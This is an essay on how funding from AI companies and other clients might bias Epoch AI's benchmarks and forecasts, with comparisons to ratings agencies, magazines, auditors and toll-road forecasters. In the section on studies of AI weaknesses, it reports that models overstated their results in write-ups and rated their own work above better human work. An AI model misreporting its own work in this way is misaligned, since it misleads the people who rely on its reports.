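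Epoch AI has kept its promise of public disclosure for Tier 4. OpenAI had already commissioned these harder problems when Epoch AI apologized, and Epoch AI disclosed this in the apology. In its posts about Tier 4 scores, Epoch AI names OpenAI as the funder and gives the number of problems OpenAI can see. OpenAI still had exclusive access, but it let Epoch AI withhold a larger share of the solutions than before, along with the corresponding problems. OpenAI's agreement to stricter terms within months supports Besiroglu's admission that Epoch AI should have pushed harder the first time.

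The benchmark's worst known fault had little to do with its funder. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumes a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI added a notice to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the group fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

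OpenAI commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data that year, so it was paying for work that exposed serious faults in a product it had bought. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts about the new version, all models' scores rose and their ranking stayed broadly similar. Every AI company benefits from higher scores, but one would also expect scores to rise when an answer key is corrected, since some models had been losing marks for correct answers.

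The ownership terms may have made the errors harder to catch. Fewer people can check any private benchmark for mistakes, and Epoch AI couldn't show most of the problems to outside experts without OpenAI's written consent.

### A benchmark that Epoch AI owns

Epoch AI reversed several of the original contract's terms for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark it piloted in early 2026 with a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Epoch AI owns this benchmark outright. It sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, and spends the proceeds on more problems. When it announced the pilot in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI committed to offer that access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity".

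OpenAI was the only buyer when the full benchmark launched in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and it still was in the autumn. Epoch AI has kept its promise, because Anthropic or Google could buy the same access, but OpenAI again has access its rivals lack. The advantage is smaller this time because a company can't train a model on the answers to problems that nobody has solved, and mathematicians can examine any solution that a verifier accepts.

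Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who proposed the problem if a verifier accepts a solution, but the stated condition doesn't cover failed attempts. A company could make thousands of attempts and the public might hear only about the one that worked, which would make its model look more reliable than it is.

Epoch AI also decides who gets credit for a solution, which gives it some room to favor the customers who buy its verifiers. It records these decisions in the changelog on its *FrontierMath* page for the open problems. In August 2026 it classed a famous algebra problem as solved by humans, although they had used AI, because the team couldn't separate the two contributions. The next day it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic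 had reported the solution and credited three people and Claude, so the credit went to a competitor of the only paying customer.

Epoch AI's decisions about how to present AI solutions don't consistently favor or disfavor AI companies. In September it added a label for joint work by humans and AI, and suggested counting such solutions as AI's wherever a tally allows only two categories. That makes AI progress look faster, which benefits OpenAI and every other developer, but the stated reason is fair, since Epoch AI applies the label where it thinks the problem would probably have stayed unsolved without AI. In June it stopped displaying failed AI attempts, which also spares the companies some embarrassment. But in March it removed a problem that already had an AI-generated solution, on the grounds that solving it wasn't worth a publication.

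### A forecast for Google DeepMind

A forecast leaves more room for judgement than a model's FrontierMath score, which is either right or wrong, so *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI in 2025, is a better place to look for a conclusion effect. It examines what will happen if companies keep increasing the computing power they use to train AI. A notice on the cover names the client and attributes all the views to the authors. Epoch AI's accompanying summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, describes the challenges of investment and electricity as "daunting" but "surmountable". Google was planning to spend heavily on data centres and would have welcomed that conclusion.

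Epoch AI had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024), which is not among the commissions the group lists. The paper estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow: electricity, chips, data and the unavoidable delays in passing signals between chips.

| | 2024 report | *AI in 2030* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by 2030 | About 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations | About 10²⁹ |
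| Cost of the computers | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Over $100 billion |
| Electricity | Likely to be the first constraint, but sufficient for a run of this size | Unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028, and solvable afterwards |
| Data | The most uncertain constraint | Hard to rule out as a bottleneck, but surmountable |
| Will companies pay? | Plausible, but outside the report's scope | Justified if their revenue keeps growing at its current rate |

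The central estimate was no more optimistic when a client was paying, and if anything it was slightly lower. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 one describes what would be feasible and the later one extends a trend. *AI in 2030* goes further on investment. In 2024 Epoch AI left open whether companies would spend so much, but in 2025 it argued that growing revenue could justify the spending. The extra year of revenue data may fully explain that change.

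This comparison can't rule out that Google DeepMind chose Epoch AI because of the views Epoch AI already held. Google DeepMind could read the 2024 report before deciding whom to hire, and a client that wants a particular answer doesn't have to press for it if it can choose a group that already agrees. Epoch AI also dates its joint report with Google DeepMind to 2024–25, so the two may have been in contact when the earlier report appeared.

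There are clearer signs that the funding affected what Epoch AI studied. *AI in 2030* concentrates on scientific research, and two of its four detailed examples are molecular biology and weather prediction, fields in which Google DeepMind is especially prominent. Epoch AI had published an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett arguing that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, not from research and development. Epoch AI acknowledges such arguments in a footnote, and explains that it chose scientific research because AI developers have made it an explicit goal. That's a legitimate reason, but it means the industry's priorities set the topic.

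The appendix on how AI could reduce greenhouse gas emissions is the part of the report most open to suspicion. It lists seven applications already in use or on trial, and the evidence for at least three of them comes from Google's own accounts of its projects. One of these is a trial in which better forecasts helped aircraft avoid leaving condensation trails. Epoch AI estimates that this could avert 0.4% of global emissions if every airline adopted it, and expects AI's electricity use to cause between 0.03% and 0.3% of global emissions in 2030. It presents the savings as rough upper bounds. It also notes that many of the applications don't need the most advanced AI, so the world could have much of the benefit without the expansion that the report describes. Nothing indicates that Google DeepMind asked for the appendix, but a reader might reasonably wonder whether a report for a different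 client would have included it.

Other parts would have disappointed a client looking for publicity. Epoch AI expected few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from current AI tools, and thought AI would probably make researchers only 10–20% more productive at the tasks it considered. It also thought AI might prove substantive mathematical results on its own before 2030 but wouldn't commit to a date, which looks cautious after the events of 2026.

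### Findings that paying companies would not have wanted

The April 2025 test of o3 is the most telling of Epoch AI's unwelcome results because it came three months after the group announced that OpenAI was paying for a harder set of problems. Epoch AI published a score less than half of what OpenAI had advertised, on a benchmark that OpenAI owned. It could have delayed the test or withheld the result to protect its client.

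Epoch AI has also published unfavorable results about other clients. xAI paid it to assess Grok 4's mathematical abilities in 2025, and that year Epoch AI reported that Grok 4 Heavy lagged behind OpenAI's and Google's best models on Tier 4. When GPT-5 Pro took the record in that comparison, Epoch AI noted that it had won by one problem, which was not a significant difference.

In 2026, several of Epoch AI's studies were about what AI still does badly. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that already had information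 about the human method did better but still did not match it.

The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

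OpenAI has commissioned far more work from Epoch AI than Anthropic has, so a group that favoured its best customer would be unlikely to have published that comparison. In September, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page had included another result in Anthropic's favour. The delay before a model begins to answer grows with the square of the prompt's length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to the length for two Claude 5 models. The October study put OpenAI's model ahead, so Epoch AI doesn't seem to favour Anthropic either.

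AI companies' interests as a group are less obvious. A finding that models can't yet do research is bad for sales, but it may help a company trying to persuade legislators that there's no emergency. A forecast of rapid progress pleases investors but alarms regulators. So Epoch AI's criticism of particular models is good evidence that no single client controls it, but much weaker evidence that payments from the industry as a whole don't influence it.

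Companies can also reward or punish Epoch AI without a contract. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.4 before release, and this in-kind support let it promptly publish a post announcing a new record. In the same post, Epoch AI reported that the model had solved none of the Open Problems, and that it seemed to have solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 paper that the problem's author hadn't known about. Including those details took some independence, because OpenAI could refuse early access next time.

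### How much a handful of cases can show

FrontierMath alone is enough to prove that a client can obtain secrecy and privileged access from a forecasting group with a good reputation. Showing that clients do not change a group's conclusions would take many more cases than Epoch AI has. If a group distorted one commission in five, a careful check of 13 commissions, the number Epoch AI had in 2025, would still have about a 5% chance of finding no distortion, since 0.8¹³ is roughly 0.055. In fact, outsiders can make a before-and-after comparison for only one major report, *AI in 2030*.

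The cases aren't a random sample either. They come from work that Epoch AI published, and any client who disliked a private report could have kept it private. Most of the unwelcome findings above also come from studies that the companies concerned hadn't commissioned. They show that Epoch AI will criticise clients in its own research, which is easier than giving a client bad news in a report the client is paying for. The FrontierMath audit is the closest example of the latter, but most of the errors it found were Epoch AI's own.

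Epoch AI's behaviour since January 2025 may also be partly due to the scandal. It knew that critics would be looking for signs of favouritism towards OpenAI, and had good reason to avoid them. A group that had not been through a similar scandal might feel less pressure to publish a client's bad results.

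## Does having many paying clients weaken the hold of any one of them?

A group with many clients can survive losing any one of them, and studies of newspapers and magazines suggest that publishers favour a payer less when they depend less on its money. But if the clients all want the same answer, their combined influence is much like that of one large client. And if a single donor supplies most of a group's money, as Coefficient Giving does for Epoch AI, having many small clients does not make the group independent of that donor.

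### What gives a payer its hold

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) sets out resource dependence theory, which explains much of an organisation's behaviour by its need for resources that others control. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, dependence varies with how important the resource is, how few suppliers control it, and how much discretion they have over who gets it.

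A payer's hold on a forecasting group grows with its share of the group's income and with the difficulty of replacing that income. Nearly every payer can withdraw, either by declining to renew a grant or by declining to buy again. Whether it has a reason to use that power depends on its stake in the answer. A foundation that supplies 60% of a group's income but doesn't care when advanced AI arrives has no motive to influence the group's forecasts of that date, while an AI company that supplies 5% may have a strong one.

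Income shares also don't count in-kind support, which can be harder to replace than money. If an investor stops paying Epoch AI for advice, another may take its place, but only OpenAI can give Epoch AI early access to an OpenAI model.

### Counting payers

A simple count of payers is misleading when one pays far more than the rest. The usual remedy is to square each payer's share of income, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

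H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Effective number of payers = 1 / H

Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. If ten payers supply 10% each, H is 0.10 and the effective number of payers is ten. If one payer supplies 70% and three others supply 10% each, H is 0.52 and the effective number is only 1.9.

Epoch AI lists eight donors whose gifts have a stated value. Coefficient Giving gave 95.6% of the total. Its share adds 0.9136 to H, the sum of the squared shares, and the other seven donors' shares together add 0.0004. The effective number of payers, 1/H, is therefore about 1.1.

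That figure leaves out Epoch AI's clients. They can be included for 2024 and 2025 by using the rough estimate of $3.5 million in fees and other unlisted income for those two years.

| Money counted | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number of payers |
|---|---|---|
| Listed donations since 2022 | 96% | 1.1 |
| Listed donations, 2024–25 | 90% | 1.2 |
| All money raised, 2024–25, if one client paid all the fees | 72% | 1.8 |
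| All money raised, 2024–25, if 13 clients paid equal fees | 72% | 1.9 |

Fees reduce Epoch AI's dependence on its main donor, but the number of clients paying them hardly matters. If the largest payer's share is s, the effective number of payers cannot exceed 1/s², however the rest is divided. That limit is about 1.9 at a share of 72%, 4 at 50%, and 16 at 25%. Epoch AI would have needed another $7.7 million from other payers to reduce Coefficient Giving's share of the money Epoch AI raised in those two years to half. If all of that had come from clients, its fees would have had to more than triple.

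### When clients want the same answer

The formula treats every payer as a separate source of pressure. Suppose a group has ten payers that each provide 10% of its income, and six of them are AI companies. If the six want different things, the effective number of payers is ten. If they all want the same answer, they form a payer bloc with 60% of the income. H is then 0.40 (0.36 from the bloc and 0.04 from the other four payers), and the effective number falls to 2.5.

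Most cases lie in between. One way to allow for this is to give each pair of payers a score a, from 0 if their interests are unrelated to 1 if they are identical, and to add 2 × a × sᵢ × sⱼ to H for that pair. The six companies make 15 pairs, so they add 0.30a in total. At a = 0.5, the effective number of payers is 4 rather than 10, so even half-agreement removes more than half of the apparent protection. Adding a client can also make a group less independent. Suppose the AI companies' interests are identical and a seventh replaces one of the unrelated payers. The group still has ten payers with 10% each, but the effective number falls from 2.5 to 1.9.

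Nobody has measured a for the clients of forecasting groups, and its value must change with the question. OpenAI and Anthropic want opposite results when Epoch AI compares their models. But when Epoch AI estimates whether AI will earn enough to justify the cost of data centres, the two companies and an investor who owns shares in chipmakers may well all want the same result. A fund that has bet against those shares would want the opposite.

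Blasco, Pin and Sobbrio (2011), in *Paying Positive to Go Negative*, mathematically modelled a magazine that learns whether each of its advertisers' products is faulty. An advertiser with a faulty product will pay to keep that quiet, while one with a good product may pay for the magazine to expose its rival. The outcome depends on how much the products tend to share the same faults. Mobile phones differ in quality, so bad news about one maker helps the others, and the magazine prints it. Cigarettes all carry much the same health risk, so bad news about one brand hurts every brand, no advertiser wants the story published, and the magazine drops it. When products tend to share faults, more competition between advertisers can make the magazine less accurate.

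Blasco and colleagues illustrate advertisers' pressure with a medical journal whose executive editor rejected an editorial questioning the value of epoetin, a drug for patients with kidney failure. The editorial had passed peer review, but the editor told its author that it went further than the marketing department would accept. Two companies sold rival brands of the drug, and doubts about its value threatened both, so having two advertisers instead of one would not have protected the journal.

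By this reasoning, Epoch AI's unflattering comparisons of its clients' models are a weak test of its independence from the AI industry, because a comparison that hurts one client can help another. Findings that would hurt all the large AI companies at once are a better test, but there are far fewer of them.

Comparing several forecasting groups is a poor way to detect a slant if the groups share the same clients. *Concentration and self-censorship in commercial media* (Germano and Meier, 2013) presents another theoretical model, in which every outlet in a market can underreport a topic that is sensitive for advertisers. If a few AI companies paid all the main forecasting groups, agreement among the groups would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

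### How advertising freed newspapers from political parties

The best historical support for earned revenue comes from American newspapers. In the 1880s most were openly Republican or Democratic, and the parties rewarded them with public money and expected support in return. Brooklyn, for example, allowed up to $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars) for four party newspapers to print its new laws. When the Democratic *Detroit Free Press* refused to back the party's presidential candidate in 1872, its editor had to raise the money to buy out an owner who disagreed.

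*Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova 2011) found that newspapers were more likely to be independent of political parties in places with higher advertising revenue. In the 2009 working paper, Petrova took the political affiliation, circulation and advertising rates of 7,319 newspapers from a directory published for advertisers, covering 1880 to 1885. She compared newspapers within the same county as local advertising became more or less profitable. A one-standard-deviation rise in profitability made a newspaper 2.4 percentage points more likely to be independent. The effect is small, but by her calculation the growth of advertising accounted for about a third of the increase in independent newspapers over the period. New newspapers were also more likely to start out independent where advertising was more profitable.

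Advertising and independent newspapers might have grown in the same places for some other reason, such as a change in readers' politics. To test for this, Petrova used local rules on outdoor advertising in Massachusetts. Many towns had restricted billboards after an 1873 scandal in which a patent-medicine company painted its slogan on a rock near Niagara Falls. The restrictions pushed advertisers towards newspapers for reasons unrelated to the press. The test found an effect in the same direction, but it was implausibly large, at 44 to 73 percentage points, which Petrova thinks is probably due to measurement error elsewhere. The test is therefore better evidence that advertising helped newspapers become independent than of the size of the effect.

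Advertising didn't make every newspaper independent. Independent newspapers were less common in county capitals, where officials had printing contracts to hand out, even though advertising rates there were higher. And while 280 newspapers left a party during the period, 259 independent ones joined a party. Many of those 259 had started as independents and joined after a year or two, usually because they were short of money. A forecasting group that gives up a patron before its other income can support it may also soon need a new one.

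How far this carries over to forecasting depends on what the payers want. Most newspaper advertisers wanted to reach readers. They had little interest in how a newspaper covered an election, and a slanted newspaper lost readers and therefore advertising. An AI company that commissions a benchmark from Epoch AI, however, is buying research about its own industry. A closer parallel to the advertisers would be a large number of subscribers who each pay a little for accurate data and have no stake in the results. Petrova's study also uses "independent" to mean free from party control, and it notes that independent newspapers were not necessarily less biased.

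### When the advertiser is also the subject

Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, studied a case closer to that of a forecasting group, in which publications assess the products of companies that pay them. They collected mentions of mutual funds from 1997 to 2002 in three personal finance magazines and two newspapers, and tested whether a publication was more likely to mention a fund whose parent company had advertised in it over the previous year. They controlled for the fund's past returns, fees, size and independent ratings, and for how much the company advertised elsewhere.

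| Publication | Mutual fund advertising per year | Share of its advertising revenue | Did mentions favour its advertisers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | $48.5 million | 3.8% | No |
| *The New York Times* | $14.0 million | 1.1% | No |
| *Money* | $22.1 million | 15% | Yes |
| *SmartMoney* | $8.7 million | 16% | Yes |
| *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* | $12.2 million | 28% | Yes |

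*The Wall Street Journal* received more money from fund companies than any of the magazines and showed no sign of favouring them, while *SmartMoney* received the least and did favour them. Resource dependence theory predicts this pattern because it ties a payer's influence to its share of income rather than the amount it pays.

The magazines did their advertisers sizeable favours. For every $1 million a company spent on advertising in *Money*, each of its funds became 0.2 percentage points more likely to appear in the magazine's annual list of 100 recommended funds, compared with a typical chance of 0.5%. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that eight or nine of the 100 funds owed their places to advertising. Companies that had started advertising in *Money* in the six months before the list came out were also more likely to have a fund on it.

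Five publications are too few to prove that the share of income made the difference. The column in *The Wall Street Journal* mostly reported news about funds and seldom recommended any, so it had fewer chances to favour advertisers. Newspapers and personal finance magazines also differ in their editors, readers and traditions. But Blasco and colleagues cite research by Rinallo and Basuroy that found a similar pattern in another industry, where publications with more diversified advertising income gave advertisers less preferential coverage.

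The magazines' advertisers were rivals, but this did not keep the lists unbiased. A fund company gains a lot from its own place on a list of 100 and loses very little from any one competitor's, so none of them had much reason to object to a favour for another. AI companies have a stronger reason to watch a benchmark on which only one of them can be first. This suggests that conflicting interests protect rankings of leading models better than they protect long lists, surveys and case studies, which can mention one client favourably without obviously harming anyone else.

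The bias did readers little harm in this case, because the advertisers' funds later performed about as well as the funds they displaced. Independence from advertisers did not guarantee good advice either. *Consumer Reports* accepts no advertising, but the American stock funds it recommended trailed similar funds by 0.13 percentage points a month. That gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for risk.

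### Credit rating agencies with hundreds of clients

Evidence from credit ratings gives less support to the view that having many clients protects independence. Banks that bundle loans into securities pay agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch to rate those securities. In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) examined 1,404 pairings of an agency with a deal, most of them European, from 1999 to 2011. For each pairing, they totalled the value of all the securities the agency had rated for the same bank in the surrounding twelve months. They also had data on how many of the underlying loans were behind on payments and on the safeguards built into each deal.

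Credit rating agencies gave better ratings to the banks that brought them more business. Efing and Hau converted each set of ratings into the extra interest that investors would typically demand at that level. An increase of one standard deviation in shared business lowered this extra interest by 41%, or about 0.04 percentage points for an average deal. The same bank tended to get better ratings from the agency to which it gave more work, so the result can't simply reflect some banks being more trustworthy than others.

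These agencies did not depend on one client. S&P's largest client in the data, Banco Santander, brought it $314 billion of securities. Issuers sold nearly $7 trillion in all, so Santander was probably less than a tenth of S&P's business of this kind. The study measures the volume of business, not its share of an agency's income, so it can't show how small a client must be before favours disappear. But it shows that having hundreds of clients is not enough to prevent favours, at least when a few large clients return repeatedly and can easily go to a competitor.

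A client's importance to the staff who serve it may explain this better than its importance to the whole firm. Efing and Hau quote the US Justice Department's complaint against S&P, which describes a 2004 memo giving client relationship managers a role in discussions of rating criteria. A client that provides 5% of a firm's revenue may provide half the revenue from one manager's accounts. In a group of a few dozen researchers, one large contract could likewise pay for most of a small team.

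The favours were larger for complicated deals, which outsiders find harder to check. They were also larger in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, when few loans were failing and a generous rating carried little risk. Long-range AI forecasts are also hard to check, and the AI industry is in a boom.

A group with more clients also has more occasions on which it might give way. Suppose one large client has a 20% chance of getting a softened report. If 20 small clients replace it and each has only a 2% chance, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 33%, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ is about 0.33. Each distortion may matter less than before, but readers who can't tell which report was softened have reason to doubt them all. (Whether agencies and auditors do better work when someone other than the subject pays them is a separate question.)

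### What research on nonprofits measures

Researchers have studied nonprofits' mix of income for decades. Froelich (1999), in *Diversification of Revenue Strategies*, used resource dependence theory to review the effects of relying on private contributions, government funding and commercial activities. Most later work is about whether nonprofits with several kinds of income are financially healthier.

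Studies disagree about whether diversifying revenue improves nonprofits' finances. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, Mark Hager and ChiaKo Hung discuss the studies they had combined in a 2019 meta-analysis and conclude that diversification sometimes helps, sometimes harms and sometimes makes no difference. More recently, *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* covered 11,335 American organisations from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification made their finances worse. Bridgespan's *Nonprofit Organizations Achieve Significant Scale by Focusing on Concentration, Not Diversification* (2024) reported that more than 90% of very large American nonprofits had raised most of their money from one category of funder. Bridgespan (2025) found that most small and midsize nonprofits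 also rely on a single category.

This research offers little evidence about independence, because it measures financial health by things like growth, operating margins and survival. A nonprofit could score well on all of these without ever publishing an unwelcome finding. Hager and Hung list autonomy among the possible benefits of diversification, but they call it an open question whether answering to many parties is better than answering to one.

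The studies also tend to count categories of income instead of payers. A charity with 100,000 small donors looks highly concentrated because all its money comes from one category, although no donor has any hold over it. A forecasting group that got half its income from one foundation and half from one AI company would look diversified, although it would have only two payers.

Pooled funds complicate the count further. MTSU's *Nonprofit news media leaders struggle to stop leaning on foundations* gives the example of Press Forward, a coalition of 20 foundations that supports journalism. Such a pool is more dependable than a single donor because it can keep paying when one foundation drops out. But if one committee decides who gets the money, a newsroom that offends the committee could lose the support of all 20 foundations at once.

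### Is the profit from fees free money?

Epoch AI can use the profit from its client work to pay for public research that no donor would fund, but the amounts are probably modest. Its fees for 2024 and 2025 came to an estimated $3.5 million. If it kept a fifth of that as profit, it would have had $700,000, enough to run the group for about seven weeks at its 2025 rate of spending. The other $2.8 million would have gone toward the clients' work, whereas Epoch AI could have spent all of a $3.5 million general support grant as it chose.

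A group can build a reserve from profit or from unspent general-support grants, and nobody can take either back. The reserve lets the group survive for a while after offending a donor or a client, which makes its refusals believable. Epoch AI's reserves probably come more from grants than from fees, since grants make up most of its income.

Fees may also discourage donors. Hager and Hung describe a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop, decides that he has done his part, and ignores a later appeal. The museum makes $15 on the book and loses a $150 donation. A forecasting group faces a similar risk if its main donor sees healthy sales and concludes that the group needs less help. If the donor cut its grants by as much as the group earned in fees, the group would depend less on the donor but have less to spend on public research, because most of the fees go toward serving clients.

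### Does a paying client prove that the work is useful?

Supporters of earned revenue also value it as a test of whether forecasts are useful. Donors can keep funding forecasts that nobody uses, but a company that pays consultants' prices presumably expects to make better decisions. For this reason, some forecasters who doubt that forecasting deserves so much charitable money want groups to sell their work. The test has some merit, because a client that keeps spending its own money on private advice when it could hire other advisers probably finds the advice useful.

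Client demand is a poor test of whether advice is accurate. In the study of mutual funds, a favourable mention brought a fund new money worth 7 to 15% of its assets over the following year, yet most of the publications' recommendations did no better than the average fund. Investors acted on advice of little value even though they could check it against clear monthly returns, and buyers of forecasts for 2035 have much less evidence to check against.

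Willingness to pay is almost useless as a measure of the value of open research, because an open forecast is a public good. Once Epoch AI publishes an estimate, anyone can use it for free, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Suppose a study costs $300,000 and is worth $500 to each of 10,000 officials, journalists and researchers. Its total value is $5 million, but no single reader would pay $300,000 for it, and each can hope that someone else will. A private report worth $400,000 to one investor would easily find a buyer. A group that judged its work by sales would choose the investor's report, even though the open study is worth more than twelve times as much.

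Prices also reflect how much money the buyer has and what else it hopes to gain. A hedge fund can pay more than a legislator's office for the same forecast, and may pay extra to see it before its competitors do. Part of its profit then comes at the expense of other traders, so the price overstates the benefit to society. An AI company may pay for a benchmark partly because a high score on it will impress customers.

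Someone may still pay for a public good if they gain enough from it. Coefficient Giving relies on Epoch AI's estimates to plan its own grants, and it funds Epoch AI even though anyone can read the estimates for free. Its grants to Epoch AI therefore show some willingness to pay for open research, which clients have the least reason to buy.

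## Do paying clients get the conclusions they want?

Paying clients often get a favourable verdict when they want one to show to other people, especially if they choose the expert and nobody checks the work. They seem to get less flattering work when they need an accurate answer for their own decisions. The evidence comes mainly from bond ratings, pollution audits, traffic forecasts and drug trials. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of AI forecasts, so conclusions about forecasting groups depend heavily on which of these fields their client work most resembles.

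### A rating agency that changed who paid

The rating agency S&P used to charge investors for its ratings of corporate bonds. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done for four years. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this switch to measure how the source of payment affects ratings. S&P's ratings might also have changed for other reasons, so the paper compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978.

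While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This cut the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had relaxed its standards for all bonds, the other bonds' ratings should have risen too.

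The comparison shows that similar bonds got different ratings when issuers paid instead of investors, but it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, since an investor might prefer an unnecessary warning to an unexpected loss.

An AI company that commissions an evaluation of its own model is in much the same position as a bond issuer, because it pays for a judgment of itself that outsiders will rely on. A slant is harder to detect in AI because few forecasts can be compared with one on the same question from another group with a different payer. Jiang and colleagues could detect a shift of a fifth of a rating category only because two agencies had rated the same bonds. A shift that small can't be seen in any single rating.

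### When polluters choose their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must each hire and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions every year. The rules bar an auditor from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, when a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. At that price, some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

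*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid it a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the engineers'.

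Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit, often by recording a figure just below it. The new system cut the share of false reports to roughly 6%. The plants then reduced their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

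The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Random assignment stops a plant from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one, but the plant could still bribe an auditor whom nobody checks. If plants could choose their auditors, a firm known for leniency would attract customers despite occasional checks.

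The results apply only partly to AI. Gujarat's factories bought audits because the law required them, so they gained nothing from a strict auditor. AI companies mostly buy evaluations voluntarily, often because they want outsiders to believe the results. Some AI work is also easier to check than the rest. The engineers typically repeated a reading within ten days, and a second group could rerun a benchmark about as quickly, but a forecast about 2035 can't be checked against the outcome until then.

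### Traffic forecasts for toll roads

Toll roads are the closest match to paid AI forecasting, because consultants forecast the traffic for a client and anyone can later compare the forecast with the actual traffic. BITRE (2019), the Australian government's transport research bureau, reviewed S&P's data on 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels worldwide. First-year traffic averaged 23% below forecast, and the shortfall had barely shrunk by the fifth year. On toll-free roads, traffic averaged only about 4% below forecast. The spread of errors was similar for both kinds of road, according to the World Bank's (2022) summary of work by the traffic forecaster Robert Bain. Toll-road forecasts were therefore nearly as precise as the others, but they tended to be too high.

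S&P's first study, of 32 toll roads, also compared forecasts that banks commissioned with those that came from anyone else, such as public agencies and companies bidding to build the road. *Understanding and Accommodating Risk and Uncertainty in Toll Road Projects* (Lemp and Kockelman, 2009) gives the results for each group.

| Risk of the project | First-year traffic as a share of forecast, bank as client | The same, other clients |
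|---|---|---|
| Low | About 90% | About 80% |
| Average | About 80% | About 65% |
| High | About 70% | About 45% |

A bank that lends for a road may not be repaid if too few drivers use it, so it needs to know how low traffic could be. A bidder or a public agency often needs a high forecast to get the road built. The gap between forecasts for the two kinds of client grew with the risk of the project, from 10 percentage points to 25, presumably because uncertain projects gave forecasters more room for convenient assumptions.

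The exact figures are uncertain because the 32 roads were split into six groups of about five. Wanting an accurate forecast helped, but even the banks' forecasts were too high at every level of risk.

Some of this optimism may have arisen without any bias among forecasters. Governments tend to award a toll road to the company that offers the most money, which will often be the one with the highest traffic forecast. Suppose five bidders each obtain an honest forecast, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 26%, the spread in S&P's data. The highest forecast will be about 30% too high on average, so actual traffic would be 23% below it. This matches the average shortfall that S&P found. In practice, forecasters use much of the same data and make some of the same mistakes, so the effect of choosing the highest bid would be smaller. But *Travel Demand Forecasts* (Bain, 2016)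 reports that the losing bidders for failed Australian toll roads had forecasts only about half as high as the winners'.

Bain also blames the way clients paid. Traffic consultants on these projects earned large success fees and were promised further work, while sponsors either hired no independent auditor of the forecasts or reduced the auditor's role. BITRE reproduces Bain's list of 21 ways to inflate a forecast. Many involve choices that any forecaster has to make, such as which past years define the trend, which outliers to discard, and how quickly drivers will start using a new road. A consultant can make each choice in the client's favour and still defend it. Someone forecasting demand for AI chips has to make similar choices.

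Investors did eventually find the errors. Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel went into receivership in January 2010, four months after a $144 million legal action began against its forecasters. The failure of Brisbane's CLEM7 tunnel led to a $150 million class action and a $1.7 billion claim by its receivers. By then, the forecasts had served their purpose of getting the tunnels financed. Clients can also obscure an error. Brisbane's council insisted that traffic on its Go Between Bridge was above forecast, but Bain found that the forecasts appeared to have been revised.

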